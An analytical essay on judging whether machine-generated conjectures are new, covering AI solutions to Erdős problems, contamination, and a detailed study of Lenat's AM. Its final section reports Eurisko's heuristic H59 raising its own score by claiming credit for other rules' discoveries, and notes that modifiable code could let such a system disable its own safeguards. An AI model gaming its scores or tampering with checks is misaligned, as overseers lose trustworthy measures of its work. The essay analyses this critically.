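# Measuring novelty in machine-generated conjectures and hypotheses

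## What does it mean for a machine's conjecture to be new?

Automated discovery is the branch of artificial intelligence research that builds programs to propose mathematical conjectures, scientific hypotheses and new concepts. A conjecture is a precise statement, usually mathematical, proposed as true without a proof. A hypothesis is a proposed explanation or prediction about the world that an experiment could support or refute. A generator is a system that produces either one. Researchers have built generators since the 1970s and have had trouble from the start telling which outputs were discoveries.

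In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described his program AM. It began with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets, and 250 rules of thumb for defining and studying new concepts. The starting concepts did not include numbers. In about an hour of running, AM reached the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also identified the primes, as the numbers with exactly two divisors, and reached the statement that every number breaks down into primes in exactly one way.

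Lenat had not put the primes into his program AM, so they were new to the system when it produced them. But Greek mathematicians knew them more than two thousand years ago, so they were already in the prior record, which is everything published or otherwise known when an output appears. An output that is new to the system but already in the prior record is a rediscovery.

Someone who says that a machine has discovered something usually asserts more than novelty. The claim runs together five questions:

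1. Is the output true?
2. Is it new to the record, meaning absent from it and not an immediate restatement of anything in it?
3. Is it non-trivial? A trivial output follows at once from known results or definitions, even if nobody has written it down.
4. Is it important, in the sense that people in the field value it?
5. Is it the machine's own work, or did a person supply the decisive part?

An output can meet any four of these criteria and fail the fifth. AM's concept of prime numbers fails only on novelty, if we accept the disputed claim that AM, rather than Lenat, did the work.

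A conjecture can be new without being true. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured an upper limit on how many pairs, among a given number of points in the plane, can lie exactly one unit apart. The conjecture was new, deep, influential and his own, and mathematicians generally believed it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model produced a counterexample, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts.

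A conjecture can be new and still be trivial. Suppose a generator, without human help, produces the statement that no cube larger than a googol is the sum of two positive cubes. The statement is true, quite possibly nobody has written it down, and it belongs to one of the most celebrated topics in number theory. But it follows immediately from Fermat's Last Theorem. It is arguably unimportant too, since the importance belongs to the theorem, but a scoring rule based on subject matter would still rate it highly.

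Erdős Problem 728, a question about when certain numbers divide others, shows the opposite combination. In January 2026 two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to produce a proof, and a second AI tool verified its logic. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" and that, to the best of his and others' knowledge, the result was not in the literature. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as minor and solvable by known methods. Barreto himself stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones, so a strict reader might also question how new it is.

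Judgments of importance are also the most likely to change later. When an amateur solved a 60-year-old problem by asking ChatGPT, Tao called the result a nice achievement but told Scientific American that "the jury is still out on the long-term significance" (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, 2026). Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Nature that one AI result was "reasonably interesting", unlike previous AI solutions to Erdős problems. Erdős's name at least gave those problems some standing, which a conjecture posed by a machine lacks.

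The remaining question is whether the machine or people produced the result. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) describes work in knot theory in which AI-guided analysis of mathematical data helped mathematicians form conjectures, which they then proved. The results were new and substantial, but people formed the conjectures. In other cases it is harder to divide the credit. Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models, gave the mathematicians Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo a high-level plan for proving a theorem, which they turned into a rigorous proof. For some parts, they kept only the machine's statements and found the proofs themselves. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) suggests rating such results on two separate scales, one for the AI's share of the work and one running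 from "negligible novelty" to "landmark breakthrough". Separating authorship from merit is a clear improvement, but the second scale still mixes novelty with importance, and a result can be entirely new but unimportant.

### New to the maker and new in history

The philosopher Margaret Boden supplied the usual terms for what happened with AM. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) calls an idea P-creative, for "psychological", if it is new to the person who generated it, however many others had it before. An idea is H-creative, for "historical", if it is P-creative and has also never occurred before in history. Boden applies both terms to programs, and counts a program's rediscovery of centuries-old scientific laws as P-creative.

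Margaret Boden thinks P-creativity, which is having an idea that is new to oneself, is the thing to explain, because the mental process is the same whether or not someone else had the idea first. Someone evaluating a discovery program has different priorities, since number theory gains nothing from another discovery of the primes. But a rediscovery can still be evidence about the method. If a program started with sets and reached primes without help, it might find something unknown in the same way.

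Boden added a qualifier in a 2010 essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, where an idea is H-creative if, "so far as we know", no one else has had it. A judgment of historical novelty is therefore provisional, since someone could later find an earlier record of the idea.

With language models, it is also uncertain whether a conjecture is new to its maker. Lenat could have printed out everything AM started with, but nobody can usefully do that for a model trained on a large part of the published literature. When Aletheia solved several Erdős problems whose solutions later turned up in old papers, its developers searched the logs of its reasoning to check that it had not taken the solutions from those papers. They concluded that the rediscoveries looked independent, but conceded that the model might have absorbed the answers in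 training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". The general term is contamination, which means that a system saw a test's answer, or strong hints of it, beforehand, and a contaminated rediscovery is new in neither of Boden's senses.

Whether a system's output counts as a discovery depends on how much mathematics the system started with. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes one extreme, a hypothetical "MathZero" that is given only the foundations and has to rediscover all of human mathematics. At the other extreme, a system with access to all known mathematics makes a discovery only if it goes beyond what is known.

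In *EURISKO* (1983), which introduced Eurisko, the successor to his program AM, Lenat wrote that any program claiming to be a "discovery program" should aspire to two goals. It should use the same methods to discover concepts, conjectures and heuristics (rules of thumb) in several domains, and it should make at least a few useful discoveries that are "genuinely new (to mankind)". He admitted that AM did not meet these criteria well.

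The requirement that a program make new discoveries combines historical novelty with usefulness. The requirement that it work in several domains is easier to overlook, and it bears on whether the output is the program's work or its programmer's. Lenat acknowledged that AM's rules, which seemed general and obvious, might have encoded known mathematics. In that case AM would have been recovering what he had put in. That explanation would be less plausible if the rules also worked on quite different subjects. A program could meet one requirement without the other, by rediscovering old results in ten fields or by finding one new theorem with rules that fit nothing else.

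Lenat also thought that mathematics had been an unlucky choice for AM. He wrote that every field has concepts that are easy to discover, but that people have explored mathematics for millennia and have already found nearly all of its easy ones.

### Why novelty is harder to check than truth

In mathematics, a machine can check truth. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from its axioms. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set AI systems 68 open conjectures and let Lean decide, on the principle that "an accepted proof is a proof". The checker needs the statement, the proof and the definitions they rest on. Nothing else that anyone has ever written makes a difference to the result. (A person does still have to confirm that the formal statement says what the mathematician meant.)

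Novelty offers no comparable object to examine, because calling a result new means that it is missing from the entire prior record. A single old paper refutes that claim, while a fruitless search only makes it more likely. Barreto and Price found this out ten days before their success with Problem 728. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced a solution to Problem 333, which the pair believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved autonomously and that no human had solved before. A few hours later, another user of the same website pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had resolved the problem himself, so the later proof, though no less valid, was not a discovery.

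The record is also badly indexed. The website in question, erdosproblems.com, which Thomas Bloom runs, lists a problem as "open" when, roughly, at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Answers turn up in odd places:

- An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked.
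- Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.
- Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question on the 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team, which is not where most people would look for research mathematics.

In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran the agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then marked as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia's own verifier accepted 212 answers, and mathematicians could grade 200 of these definitively. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Of the 63, 50 answered a misreading of the problem, often one that made it trivial. Of the other 13, eight were to problems already solved in the literature, which left five that seemed to be new. The experts judged that none of the five amounted to a research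 paper.

The count of five had earlier been nine. It fell because the team kept finding earlier work, not because anyone found mistakes in the proofs, and by March 2026 Feng and colleagues had reclassified one more problem as a rediscovery, leaving four. Checking the literature and the intended meaning of the problems took longer than any other step, and formal verification could not help with it. Feng and colleagues call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty", which seems right because further searching can only lower the number.

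The bound is probably looser for easy results than for hard ones. In the DeepMind team's experience, human mathematicians very rarely duplicate old work like this. The team explains the difference by saying that the AI solutions were so simple that a person who found one might not have bothered to publish it. They think it highly plausible that earlier mathematicians had also found the solutions that still look new. A claim that no earlier result exists deserves more trust when many people have studied the problem. The unit distance conjecture was famous, and specialists had written numerous papers on it, so someone would very likely have noticed a published counterexample.

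Even a result that is definitely not in the record may contain little that is new. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, solutions to open problems often recombine existing ideas, and a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small tweak that everyone had missed. Experts can need considerable time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged old work, and knowing that Lean accepts the proof does not help them do so.

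### Conjectures and hypotheses

Unlike mathematics, empirical science doesn't even have a proof checker. Foster, in *AI Agents for Science*, a University of Chicago lecture, defines a hypothesis as a specific, falsifiable proposition that links an observed pattern to a possible cause. His best example is from the 1980s, when the Chicago researcher Don Swanson noticed that papers on Raynaud's disease, a painful constriction of the blood vessels in the extremities, listed blood viscosity and platelet clumping among the key problems. Other papers described fish oil as reducing both. These findings were already published, but the two literatures never cited each other. Swanson connected them and proposed that fish oil might treat the disease.

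A computer can test a conjecture about whole numbers on millions of cases in seconds. One counterexample disproves it, and a proof settles it. Testing Swanson's hypothesis requires patients and takes months. A good result supports the hypothesis without proving it, and a bad one might only mean that the dose was wrong. Novelty is also less clear-cut for a hypothesis, because it has no canonical form. Foster distinguishes new wording from new combinations of methods, new explanations, and new knowledge validated by experiments. A proposal can easily be new only in its wording.

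Experiments are slow and expensive, so a judge, meaning a person or model that rates outputs for novelty or importance, has to decide which hypotheses to test before anyone knows which are true. Like mathematicians, judges of hypotheses have difficulty establishing that an idea is absent from earlier work, but they have no proof to rely on. Foster's lecture describes a paper that an automated system, the AI Scientist-v2, wrote for a machine-learning workshop in 2025. Its reviewers scored it above the average acceptance threshold. Critics later traced its central idea, a penalty term for training neural networks, to a 2015 paper, which had reported that the same term was less effective than the method it proposed.

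Another approach is a backtest, which hides a known discovery from a system, or cuts off the system's knowledge at some date, and checks whether it arrives at what people found. The imaginary MathZero would be a backtest on the largest scale, hiding all mathematics beyond the foundations. The evaluator can compare the system's output with a known answer instead of searching the whole record to confirm that nobody had the idea before. However, a backtest can measure novelty only in Boden's psychological sense, and only if the hidden answer has stayed out of the training data.

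## How much of AM's mathematics came from its author?

AM had no training data that could contaminate it, but Lenat knew number theory, and he chose every concept and wrote every rule that the program started with. His choices may already have laid out a path from sets to primes.

A footnote in *Evaluating AM* (1978), a version of the last chapter of Lenat's thesis, proposes a strict safeguard under which an idea of AM's counts as new only if neither the author nor the program's user already knew it. By that standard, the natural numbers, the primes and unique factorisation do not count as new.

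### How the program worked

AM stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots for things like its definition, known examples, generalisations and a "worth" between 0 and 1000. Lenat (1976) explains in his doctoral thesis, *AM*, that he supplied 115 of these records and left most of their slots blank. All the program did was fill in blanks, sometimes creating a new concept in the process.

Each of AM's tasks was to fill one slot of one concept, for instance "fill in examples of sets". AM kept pending tasks on an agenda and computed each one's priority from a list of reasons attached to it. It took the top task, ran whichever rules applied and moved on to the next. A typical run got through about 200 tasks in an hour of computing time.

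According to *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979), AM's rules, or heuristics, could fill in slots, define new concepts and add new tasks to the agenda. When AM had found very few examples of a concept, one rule proposed the task of generalising it, with the reason that a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting. Other rules raised a concept's rating when its examples showed an unexpected pattern.

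A concept's definition was a short Lisp program that tested whether an object was an example of the concept. AM could therefore make a new concept by editing a program. Lenat gives the example of a set of sets, whose definition checks that an object is a set and that all its elements are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout makes the program test for lists of lists. AM had no way to check whether an edited program was meaningful. It treated the result as the definition of some concept and, if the task came up, looked for examples.

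### From equality to the primes

*Results* (1976), another chapter of the thesis, lists the tasks of one good run in order. AM reached numbers by starting from equality. It looked for examples by testing pairs of objects, and few were equal, so the rule about rare examples led it to generalise equality.

A Lisp program would normally test two lists for equality step by step. They are equal if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. Deleting the condition on first elements makes the test accept any two lists of the same length, and deleting the condition on the rest instead makes it accept any two lists that begin with the same element. The run produced both relations, as well as some that Lenat called losers.

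AM then applied Canonize, an operation that was one of its starting concepts. Given a loose relation and a strict one, Canonize looks for a function *f* that converts one into the other. Here, *x* and *y* had to be the same size exactly when *f(x)* and *f(y)* were equal. The function it constructed replaced every element with the symbol T, so any collection of three things became the bag (T, T, T). A bag, or multiset, ignores order but allows repetition. The user renamed these bags of T's "Numbers".

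Most of arithmetic then came from operations that AM already had for bags. Bag-union combines two bags, which is addition when the bags contain only T's. Deleting an element subtracts one, bag-difference is subtraction, and bag-intersection gives the smaller of two numbers. For multiplication, AM replaced each T in one bag with a copy of the other bag and joined the copies. Inverting multiplication gave all the ways of factoring a number, and pooling the factors gave its divisors.

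Lenat's handbook article prints AM's output for the next few tasks. The program worked out the divisors of 26 numbers, and then a rule about extreme cases led it to numbers with very few divisors:

- It found no number with zero divisors.
- Only the number 1 had exactly one.
- It found 24 numbers with exactly two, and reported "no obvious conjecture" about them.
- It found 11 numbers with exactly three, such as 49, whose divisors are 1, 7 and 49. All 11 were perfect squares.

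Since the numbers with three divisors were unexpectedly squares, AM next examined their square roots. Every root had exactly two divisors, and squaring a number with two divisors always seemed to give a number with three. AM raised the ratings of all the concepts involved. The user then told AM to rename the numbers with two divisors "Primes".

The coincidence has a mathematical basis, because a number with exactly three divisors must be the square of a prime. But AM rated primes highly because two of its sets matched, which is an odd reason to value them, and it contained nothing about their role in the rest of number theory.

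AM also had no notion of proof. In the same run it conjectured that if a product is a perfect square, the numbers multiplied are squares too. A counterexample is 2 × 8 = 16. Lenat noted that the conjecture was false but "did AM no harm".

### What the runs produced

According to the later handbook article, AM defined about 300 new concepts in a couple of hours, and half of them were well known in mathematics. In the thesis's *Results*, however, 300 is the total number of concepts at the end of a run. Lenat estimates there that AM had discovered 25 winning concepts, defined 100 acceptable ones and worked on 60 losing ones. These 185 concepts and the 115 that AM started with add up to 300, so the handbook article seems to have counted Lenat's own concepts as the program's.

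Later accounts also seem to have inflated the proportion of well-known concepts. *Evaluating AM* reports 200 new concepts, of which about 130 were acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might have considered them. Only about two dozen, closer to one in eight than to one in two, were significant, meaning useful or well known to mathematicians.

Some of the losers among AM's concepts may well have been new to the mathematical literature. One operation, which Lenat thought the world would be better off without, tested whether two objects were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a third.

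Only two of AM's ideas met Lenat's own standard of being new to both author and user. One was the set of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, which begins 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 24. AM defined the set and found a regularity in the prime factors of its members. Lenat then developed a small theory about them by hand. Srinivasa Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915 and found the same regularity, though by different methods and with only partly overlapping results.

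The other idea applied Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, to geometry. AM found that any angle up to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles of prime degree, counting 0 and 1 as primes. The result is cute but trivial. Every angle is within one degree of an even number of degrees, so the result follows from Goldbach's conjecture for numbers up to 180, which is easy to check by hand.

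Lenat's claims about these results were inconsistent. The overview of his thesis states that AM discovered no mathematics new to mankind purely on its own. *Evaluating AM* credits it with a couple of ideas that were new to mankind, in the same section that reports Ramanujan's priority. The handbook article lists "a new result in number theory" about numbers with very many divisors among AM's main successes.

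Still, the numbers with many divisors are the best evidence that AM's rules could produce results their author hadn't anticipated. In a passage that the 1978 file marks for omission, Lenat recalled being unhappy that AM spent so much time on them, since he "knew" that primes were far more valuable. The rule that advised looking at extreme cases led to both primes and these numbers, and Lenat can't have written it with the latter in mind.

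### Help during the run

*Results* states that AM "received no help from the user" during its best run. The chapter's task list shows the user supplying algorithms three times, for square roots, factoring and divisors. Each time, AM had been finding examples, but inefficiently.

These algorithms did not tell AM what to study next, so Lenat could fairly call the run unguided. But AM found patterns by looking at examples, and it allotted each task only about 30 seconds of computing time on average. The algorithms for factoring and divisors came just before the work on primes and unique factorisation. With slower ones, AM might have had too few examples to find the patterns. Nobody seems to have tried the run without these algorithms.

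Lenat also chose which run to report. He described it as "perhaps the best overall run", although it did not include the few best discoveries that AM made in other runs. The whole project used about 500 hours of computing time, and Lenat spent about 600 hours modifying, debugging and experimenting with the program. That work gave his own knowledge many opportunities to get into AM, even if he never intended it.

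### The critique and the replies

The best-known critique of AM came from two British researchers, Ritchie and Hanna (1984). They used the program to illustrate a general complaint about artificial intelligence, that researchers kept building large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They thought AM's performance was impressive but its techniques were obscure.

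Lenat had drafted a reply in October 1982, to an earlier version of their paper. He wrote that he strongly agreed with its moral and only wished they had dissected someone else's program. On the details he conceded a good deal. The thesis and the program differed in several ways:

- The thesis lists 243 separate rules. The program had about 150, some of them very big, because Lenat often coded several rules that worked together as a single lump.
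- The thesis treats the rules that suggest new tasks as belonging to particular concepts. In the program they ended up in one big list, and AM ran the entire list whenever the priority of the top task fell below a threshold.
- By the thesis's own scheme, the rules for judging interest belonged with those for filling in a concept's worth. The program did not store them there, and Lenat wished he had thought of it.
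- Some rules began with a condition such as "after trying to" do something, which a simple if-then rule cannot check. To make them work, the program kept a detailed record of the current task and went through the relevant rules twice.

Lenat maintained that the rules were complicated and that the control structure was as he had described it. The earlier handbook article was blunter. It explains that AM repeatedly picks the top task and tries to carry it out, then adds, "This is the whole control structure!" The list of suggestion rules and the second pass through the rules suggest that the control structure included rather more than this.

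Some of this is bookkeeping, but the merged rules are a more serious problem. The thesis prints each rule as a line or two of general advice in English. If the code for a rule was one large block that did several jobs, a reader of the thesis couldn't tell how much specific knowledge it contained. Lenat couldn't easily measure it either. *Evaluating AM* says he would have liked to record what each heuristic contributed, but couldn't because the heuristics were interwoven in large pieces of program.

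In the draft, Lenat replied that the passages Ritchie and Hanna had found obscure were at the heart of how AM worked, because they dealt with writing and testing tiny Lisp programs. He described this as a fundamental source of the program's power, and added that what he had called a "hack" was knowledge about Lisp and not about mathematics in particular. This was a concession, because the thesis had given most of the credit to the heuristics.

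Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, published directly after the critique in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*. They discussed representation and asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts that such programs discover.

Ken Haase, who was reimplementing AM and its successor at MIT, pointed out in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had defined only a special kind of bag, not numbers. A number is what all collections of the same size have in common, and Lenat connected that idea to a bag of T's when he named the concept "Numbers". Haase anticipated the response that this complaint is merely philosophical, and he also had a more practical one about Canonize.

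### Why did AM work?

The thesis attributes AM's success to its heuristics. Lenat tested part of this claim by changing the ratings. When he gave all 115 starting concepts the same worth, AM made the same major discoveries in the same order, but took about three times as long over each. When he made it choose at random among the top 20 or so tasks, it also slowed by a factor of about three. It slowed by at least a couple of orders of magnitude only when he removed the minimum priority, equalised the starting worths and let it choose at random from the whole agenda.

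So fairly crude ratings were enough to guide AM. This result is less informative about the rules themselves, since some rule had proposed every task on the agenda. Lenat also could not test the rules by removing them. Without them, he wrote, AM "would just sit there", because the rules generated its moves as well as ranking them.

Lenat also tried the rules on plane geometry. After he added about 20 geometric concepts, AM arrived at parallel lines and at congruent and similar triangles, along with many implausible conjectures. This was a modest success. But when the user told AM that sets were more interesting than numbers, it never got beyond elementary facts about finite sets. Set theory was supposedly AM's main subject, so it's suspicious that the rules were so much better at moving from sets to arithmetic than at developing set theory itself.

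By 1983 Lenat had a different explanation for AM's success. He thought AM had been searching the space of small Lisp programs. Common mathematical functions have short definitions in Lisp, so a small edit to one useful definition often produces another. This made AM's success look to him "much more like a fluke".

If this explanation is right, the success rate should fall as definitions get longer, and it did fall as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Lenat then tried the same kind of editing on heuristics, some of which ran to more than a page, and the results were terrible. They improved once he broke the heuristics into pieces of about three lines for AM's successor, Eurisko. Lenat at least varied the supposed cause and saw the effect change, although much else about the program changed over those six years.

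The step from equality to size also fits the Lisp explanation, but it suggests Lenat's influence. Suppose he had defined set equality as a textbook does: two sets are equal if everything in the first is in the second and everything in the second is in the first. Deleting one condition leaves the subset relation, which does not define equality of size. Both definitions are correct, but only the list-based one can be turned into "same length" by a single deletion.

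Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, was not convinced by the Lisp explanation. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an artificial intelligence mailing list, he objected that AM very rarely mutated definitions at all (Dietterich, 1987). AM's task list supports this. Doubling, squaring, halving, square roots and divisors all came from operators that treat a function as a black box, for example by inverting it, composing it with another function or giving it the same argument twice. However, AM mutated the definition of equality before any of these appeared, and without that mutation it would have had no numbers for the operators to work on.

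Dietterich himself hypothesized that AM's operators generated a space dense in interesting concepts. The heuristics hardly matter in such a space, and a brute-force search would take only polynomially more computation than a guided one. He cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had used operators and brute-force search to rediscover many of AM's concepts, including addition, multiplication, square roots and exponentiation. Shen's search also reached logarithms, and none of this required tampering with the definitions of the starting concepts.

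This is strong evidence that AM's 250 heuristics were not needed to reach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence for the rest of AM's mathematics, since Dietterich's list doesn't include primes or divisors. He hypothesizes that the space is dense, but a person selected the operators and starting concepts. If nearly every path from them leads somewhere interesting, much of the credit should go to that selection.

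The bag is the clearest example of mathematics that AM got from Lenat. He conceded that "little significance can be attached" to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because the program already had bags, which are the natural way to represent what one adds or multiplies. Sets would not have worked because a set cannot contain the same element twice. The union of {T} and {T} is {T}, so one plus one would equal one.

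Canonize is even more suspicious. Haase found that AM used it only once, for the leap from bags to numbers. Its code recognised only a few simple changes to lists, such as adding, deleting or reordering elements, and it could do nothing with the concept it had produced. Haase regarded this as a design fault that helped to stop AM's progress. But it is also hard to reconcile with the handbook article, which says that Lenat did not consider it fair to insert guidance that could only guide "in a single situation". Canonize is general on paper, but AM used it only for the most important step in the run.

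Lenat did apply his rule even when it meant giving up part of AM. The program originally had "Intuitions", small simulations of the physical world that it could experiment on. He removed them when it became clear that AM could use them to derive only relationships he had foreseen. He also warned against fixing a missed discovery by adding a rule that led only to that discovery, since the rule would just encode the result.

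More than ten years after AM, Dietterich complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of these explanations. He counted three from Lenat alone, the latest being that AM and Eurisko stopped making progress because they lacked common knowledge about the world. Some of the explanations are compatible. On the available evidence, the starting concepts and Canonize probably account for most of the arithmetic, and the ratings mainly made AM faster. The strongest case for crediting the rules is the later work on divisors and primes, where the same general advice led to several results, one of them new to Lenat.

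### What the recovered code could settle

For decades this question was hard to investigate further, because no copy of the program was in circulation and Lenat said he had not kept one. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer searched for file names from Lenat's thesis and found his old files in SAILDART, a public archive of Stanford files. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes the discovery and links to a repository of the AM code.

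Anyone who can read 1970s Lisp can use the code to count the rules, see how large the lumps are and find out what Canonize could recognise. With a working copy, one could also repeat the best run, withhold the algorithms that the user supplied, or remove the bags. However, Lenat changed the program from month to month, so the surviving files may not match the version that produced the famous run.

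According to the announcement, someone has run Eurisko "with almost no changes" in a revived version of its original programming environment. The announcement includes no run of AM and no comparison of the code with Ritchie and Hanna's objections. Until somebody does this work, the figure of 150 rules depends on Lenat's recollection.

### Measuring the builder's share

Lenat's removal experiments suggest a general method of taking away one piece of what the builder supplied and seeing which results disappear. In 2001 Simon Colton, Alison Pease and Graeme Ritchie, a co-author of the 1984 critique, proposed a measure of this kind, which compares what a program produces with and without a given item of input knowledge. It also takes account of the inspiring set, the results that the builder already had in mind. A program is fine-tuned if the knowledge in it serves only to reproduce those results.

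One can write the idea like this. Let *V(K)* be the set of valuable outputs that a program produces from starting knowledge *K*, and let *I* be the inspiring set. Removing an item *k* loses the outputs

*D(k)* = *V(K)* \ *V(K − k)*,

that is, everything in *V(K)* that the program no longer produces without *k*. If *D(k)* contains something, but nothing outside *I*, then *k* has contributed only what the builder already had, which is the mark of fine-tuning.

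The following table applies the test to AM, treating everything Lenat knew beforehand as the inspiring set. Lenat removed equality in an actual run and found that AM could no longer reach numbers. The other rows are worked out on paper from AM's recorded route.

| Starting concept removed | Known results lost | Results new to Lenat lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-intersection | The smaller of two numbers | None |
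| Bag-union | Addition, Goldbach's conjecture | Goldbach's conjecture applied to angles |
| Equality | Numbers and everything built on them | Goldbach's conjecture applied to angles; numbers with more divisors than any smaller number |

Bag-intersection fails the test, which seems harsh. Lenat gave AM the same family of operations for bags, sets and lists, so he is unlikely to have included this one to find the smaller of two numbers.

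Canonize, however, would pass. Without it AM would presumably never have reached numbers, so the results that were new to Lenat would also disappear, and *D(k)* would extend beyond the inspiring set. Yet Canonize looks more like a device for producing one known result than any other item does. The test goes wrong because it credits an item with every later result that depends on it. Counting only what an item contributes directly, or how many separate times the program uses it, would be more informative.

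Removing one item at a time also overlooks substitutes. If Lenat had left out bags, AM would still have had lists, and joining two lists of T's end to end is also addition. The test might then suggest that neither bags nor lists mattered, even though AM needed one of them. Testing every pair of starting concepts would reveal this, but 115 concepts make 6,555 pairs, which would have taken about nine months on Lenat's machine at an hour per run. He wrote that the corresponding questions about subsets of heuristics would not all "get answered in our universe's lifetime". Testing the pairs of concepts should be manageable on a modern computer.

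In 2026, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two scales that give another way to assess the builder's share. The autonomy scale has three grades, for results that are mainly human work, results of collaboration, and results the AI reached essentially on its own.

AM's rediscovery of prime numbers would be graded near the top for autonomy and at the bottom for significance. The significance grade is right, but the autonomy grade is misleading because it reflects the help people gave with a particular result, and Lenat gave nearly all of his help before the run began. A removal test can detect that kind of help in a program with 115 starting concepts. For a language model like the one behind DeepMind's Aletheia, the equivalent test would require removing material from the training data and retraining the model.

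## How did Eurisko inflate its own scores?

AM could not add to its heuristics, which became less useful as it moved away from set theory. The share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a profile based partly on an interview with Lenat. Lenat therefore designed Eurisko to find new heuristics as well as new concepts. It handled both in the same way, so its rules could examine, change and delete one another.

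Scores mattered much more in Eurisko than in AM, where crude ratings were good enough. Eurisko relied on scores to tell good rules from bad ones, and the rules could change the scores.

### What the scores measured

Eurisko stored each concept and each heuristic as a "unit", a record like AM's, and rated it from 0 to 1000. The unit Lenat prints for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, has two ratings. "Worth" estimated how useful energy guns were on a ship. "MyWorth" estimated how useful the record itself had been to Eurisko, based on factors such as how much computing time it had wasted and how many changes to it had been fruitful.

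Both ratings began at 500. The gun's Worth depended on who won simulated battles. It fell to 100 because a ship could buy enough armour to make itself immune to energy guns, and ships that carried them kept losing. MyWorth depended on Eurisko's records of its own work. It fell to 400 after the program had spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons, with little success.

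Even the first rating could not show why a weapon was bad. Eurisko inferred from the energy gun's poor results that a weapon that cannot hit at one of the ranges is probably not worth having in quantity. Lenat thought this rule was sound, but the gun's main problem was armour rather than range.

The ratings also affected what Eurisko did next. It chose a topic, then a task within that topic, then the rules to apply to the task. When two rules were otherwise tied, it preferred the one with the higher Worth. Each unit recorded its creator, which could be a person or a heuristic. A heuristic's Worth rose when its discoveries did well, though Lenat gives no formula for the increase.

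Eurisko could work as Lenat intended. In one case, it tried to generalise a successful heuristic, H12, by changing "and" to "or" in its quick test for whether it might apply. The new version passed that test much more often, but it was useful no more often and saved no time. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these prohibitions were likely to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each of them only some of the time, recorded the results, and eventually kept two.

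### How H59 reached 999

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, and it quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat recalls examining it with some excitement and being unable to see what was so good about it. After monitoring it carefully, he worked out what was happening:

1. Another heuristic produced a conjecture, and the conjecture received a high Worth.
2. H59 added its own name to the list of the conjecture's discoverers.
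3. Eurisko rewarded the discoverers, including H59.
4. The same thing happened with the next valuable conjecture, and H59's Worth rose again.

H59's higher Worth would also have given it priority over other rules, and so more opportunities to add its name.

A simple formula shows why this works so well. Let *C(h)* be the set of conjectures that list heuristic *h* as a discoverer, and let *W(c)* be the Worth of conjecture *c*. Suppose that a heuristic's score is the average Worth of its conjectures:

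*S(h)* = (1/|*C(h)*|) Σ *W(c)*, summed over all *c* in *C(h)*.

A heuristic that produces one conjecture worth 900 and nine worth 300 has an average score of 360. If H59 puts its name only on conjectures worth at least 900, it scores at least 900 without producing any. Adding up the Worths instead of averaging them would not prevent this, because H59 could put its name on every good conjecture in the system.

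The removal test described for AM would have caught H59. If Lenat had deleted H59 and repeated the run, the same conjectures should have appeared, since other heuristics had produced them all. Eurisko scored heuristics by the names recorded on each discovery, which is a good measure of contribution only if those names are accurate.

Eurisko generated many variations on its rules, and one of them, H59, happened to put its own name on other rules' work, which the scoring favoured. Johnson writes that H59 had, in effect, "learned how to cheat", but the phrase suggests too much, because H59 had no goal of a high score. The general term for this is reward exploitation, which means raising a score without delivering what the score was meant to measure.

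### Why the safeguard had to be out of reach

Lenat found this kind of exploitation particularly difficult to prevent because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard he might add. If he had written a rule that removed a heuristic's name from any conjecture it had not helped to produce, other heuristics could have modified or deleted that rule. This could have happened without any intent, since Eurisko was constantly experimenting with its rules. Any experiment that happened to disable the check would have raised the scores of heuristics like H59.

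Lenat's eventual solution was a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. This was a retreat from his original design. He had wanted rules about rules to be ordinary rules, and had even stored the program's control procedure as concepts so that Eurisko could rewrite it. (When it did, he reports, the result was always bugs.)

Protecting the code can stop a heuristic from forging the records, but it can't make the records measure the right thing. A heuristic that produced worthless conjectures without forging anything could still score well if other rules overrated them. Lenat also discovered H59 only because he wanted to know why its score was so high, and he might never have looked closely at a similar rule with a Worth of 600.

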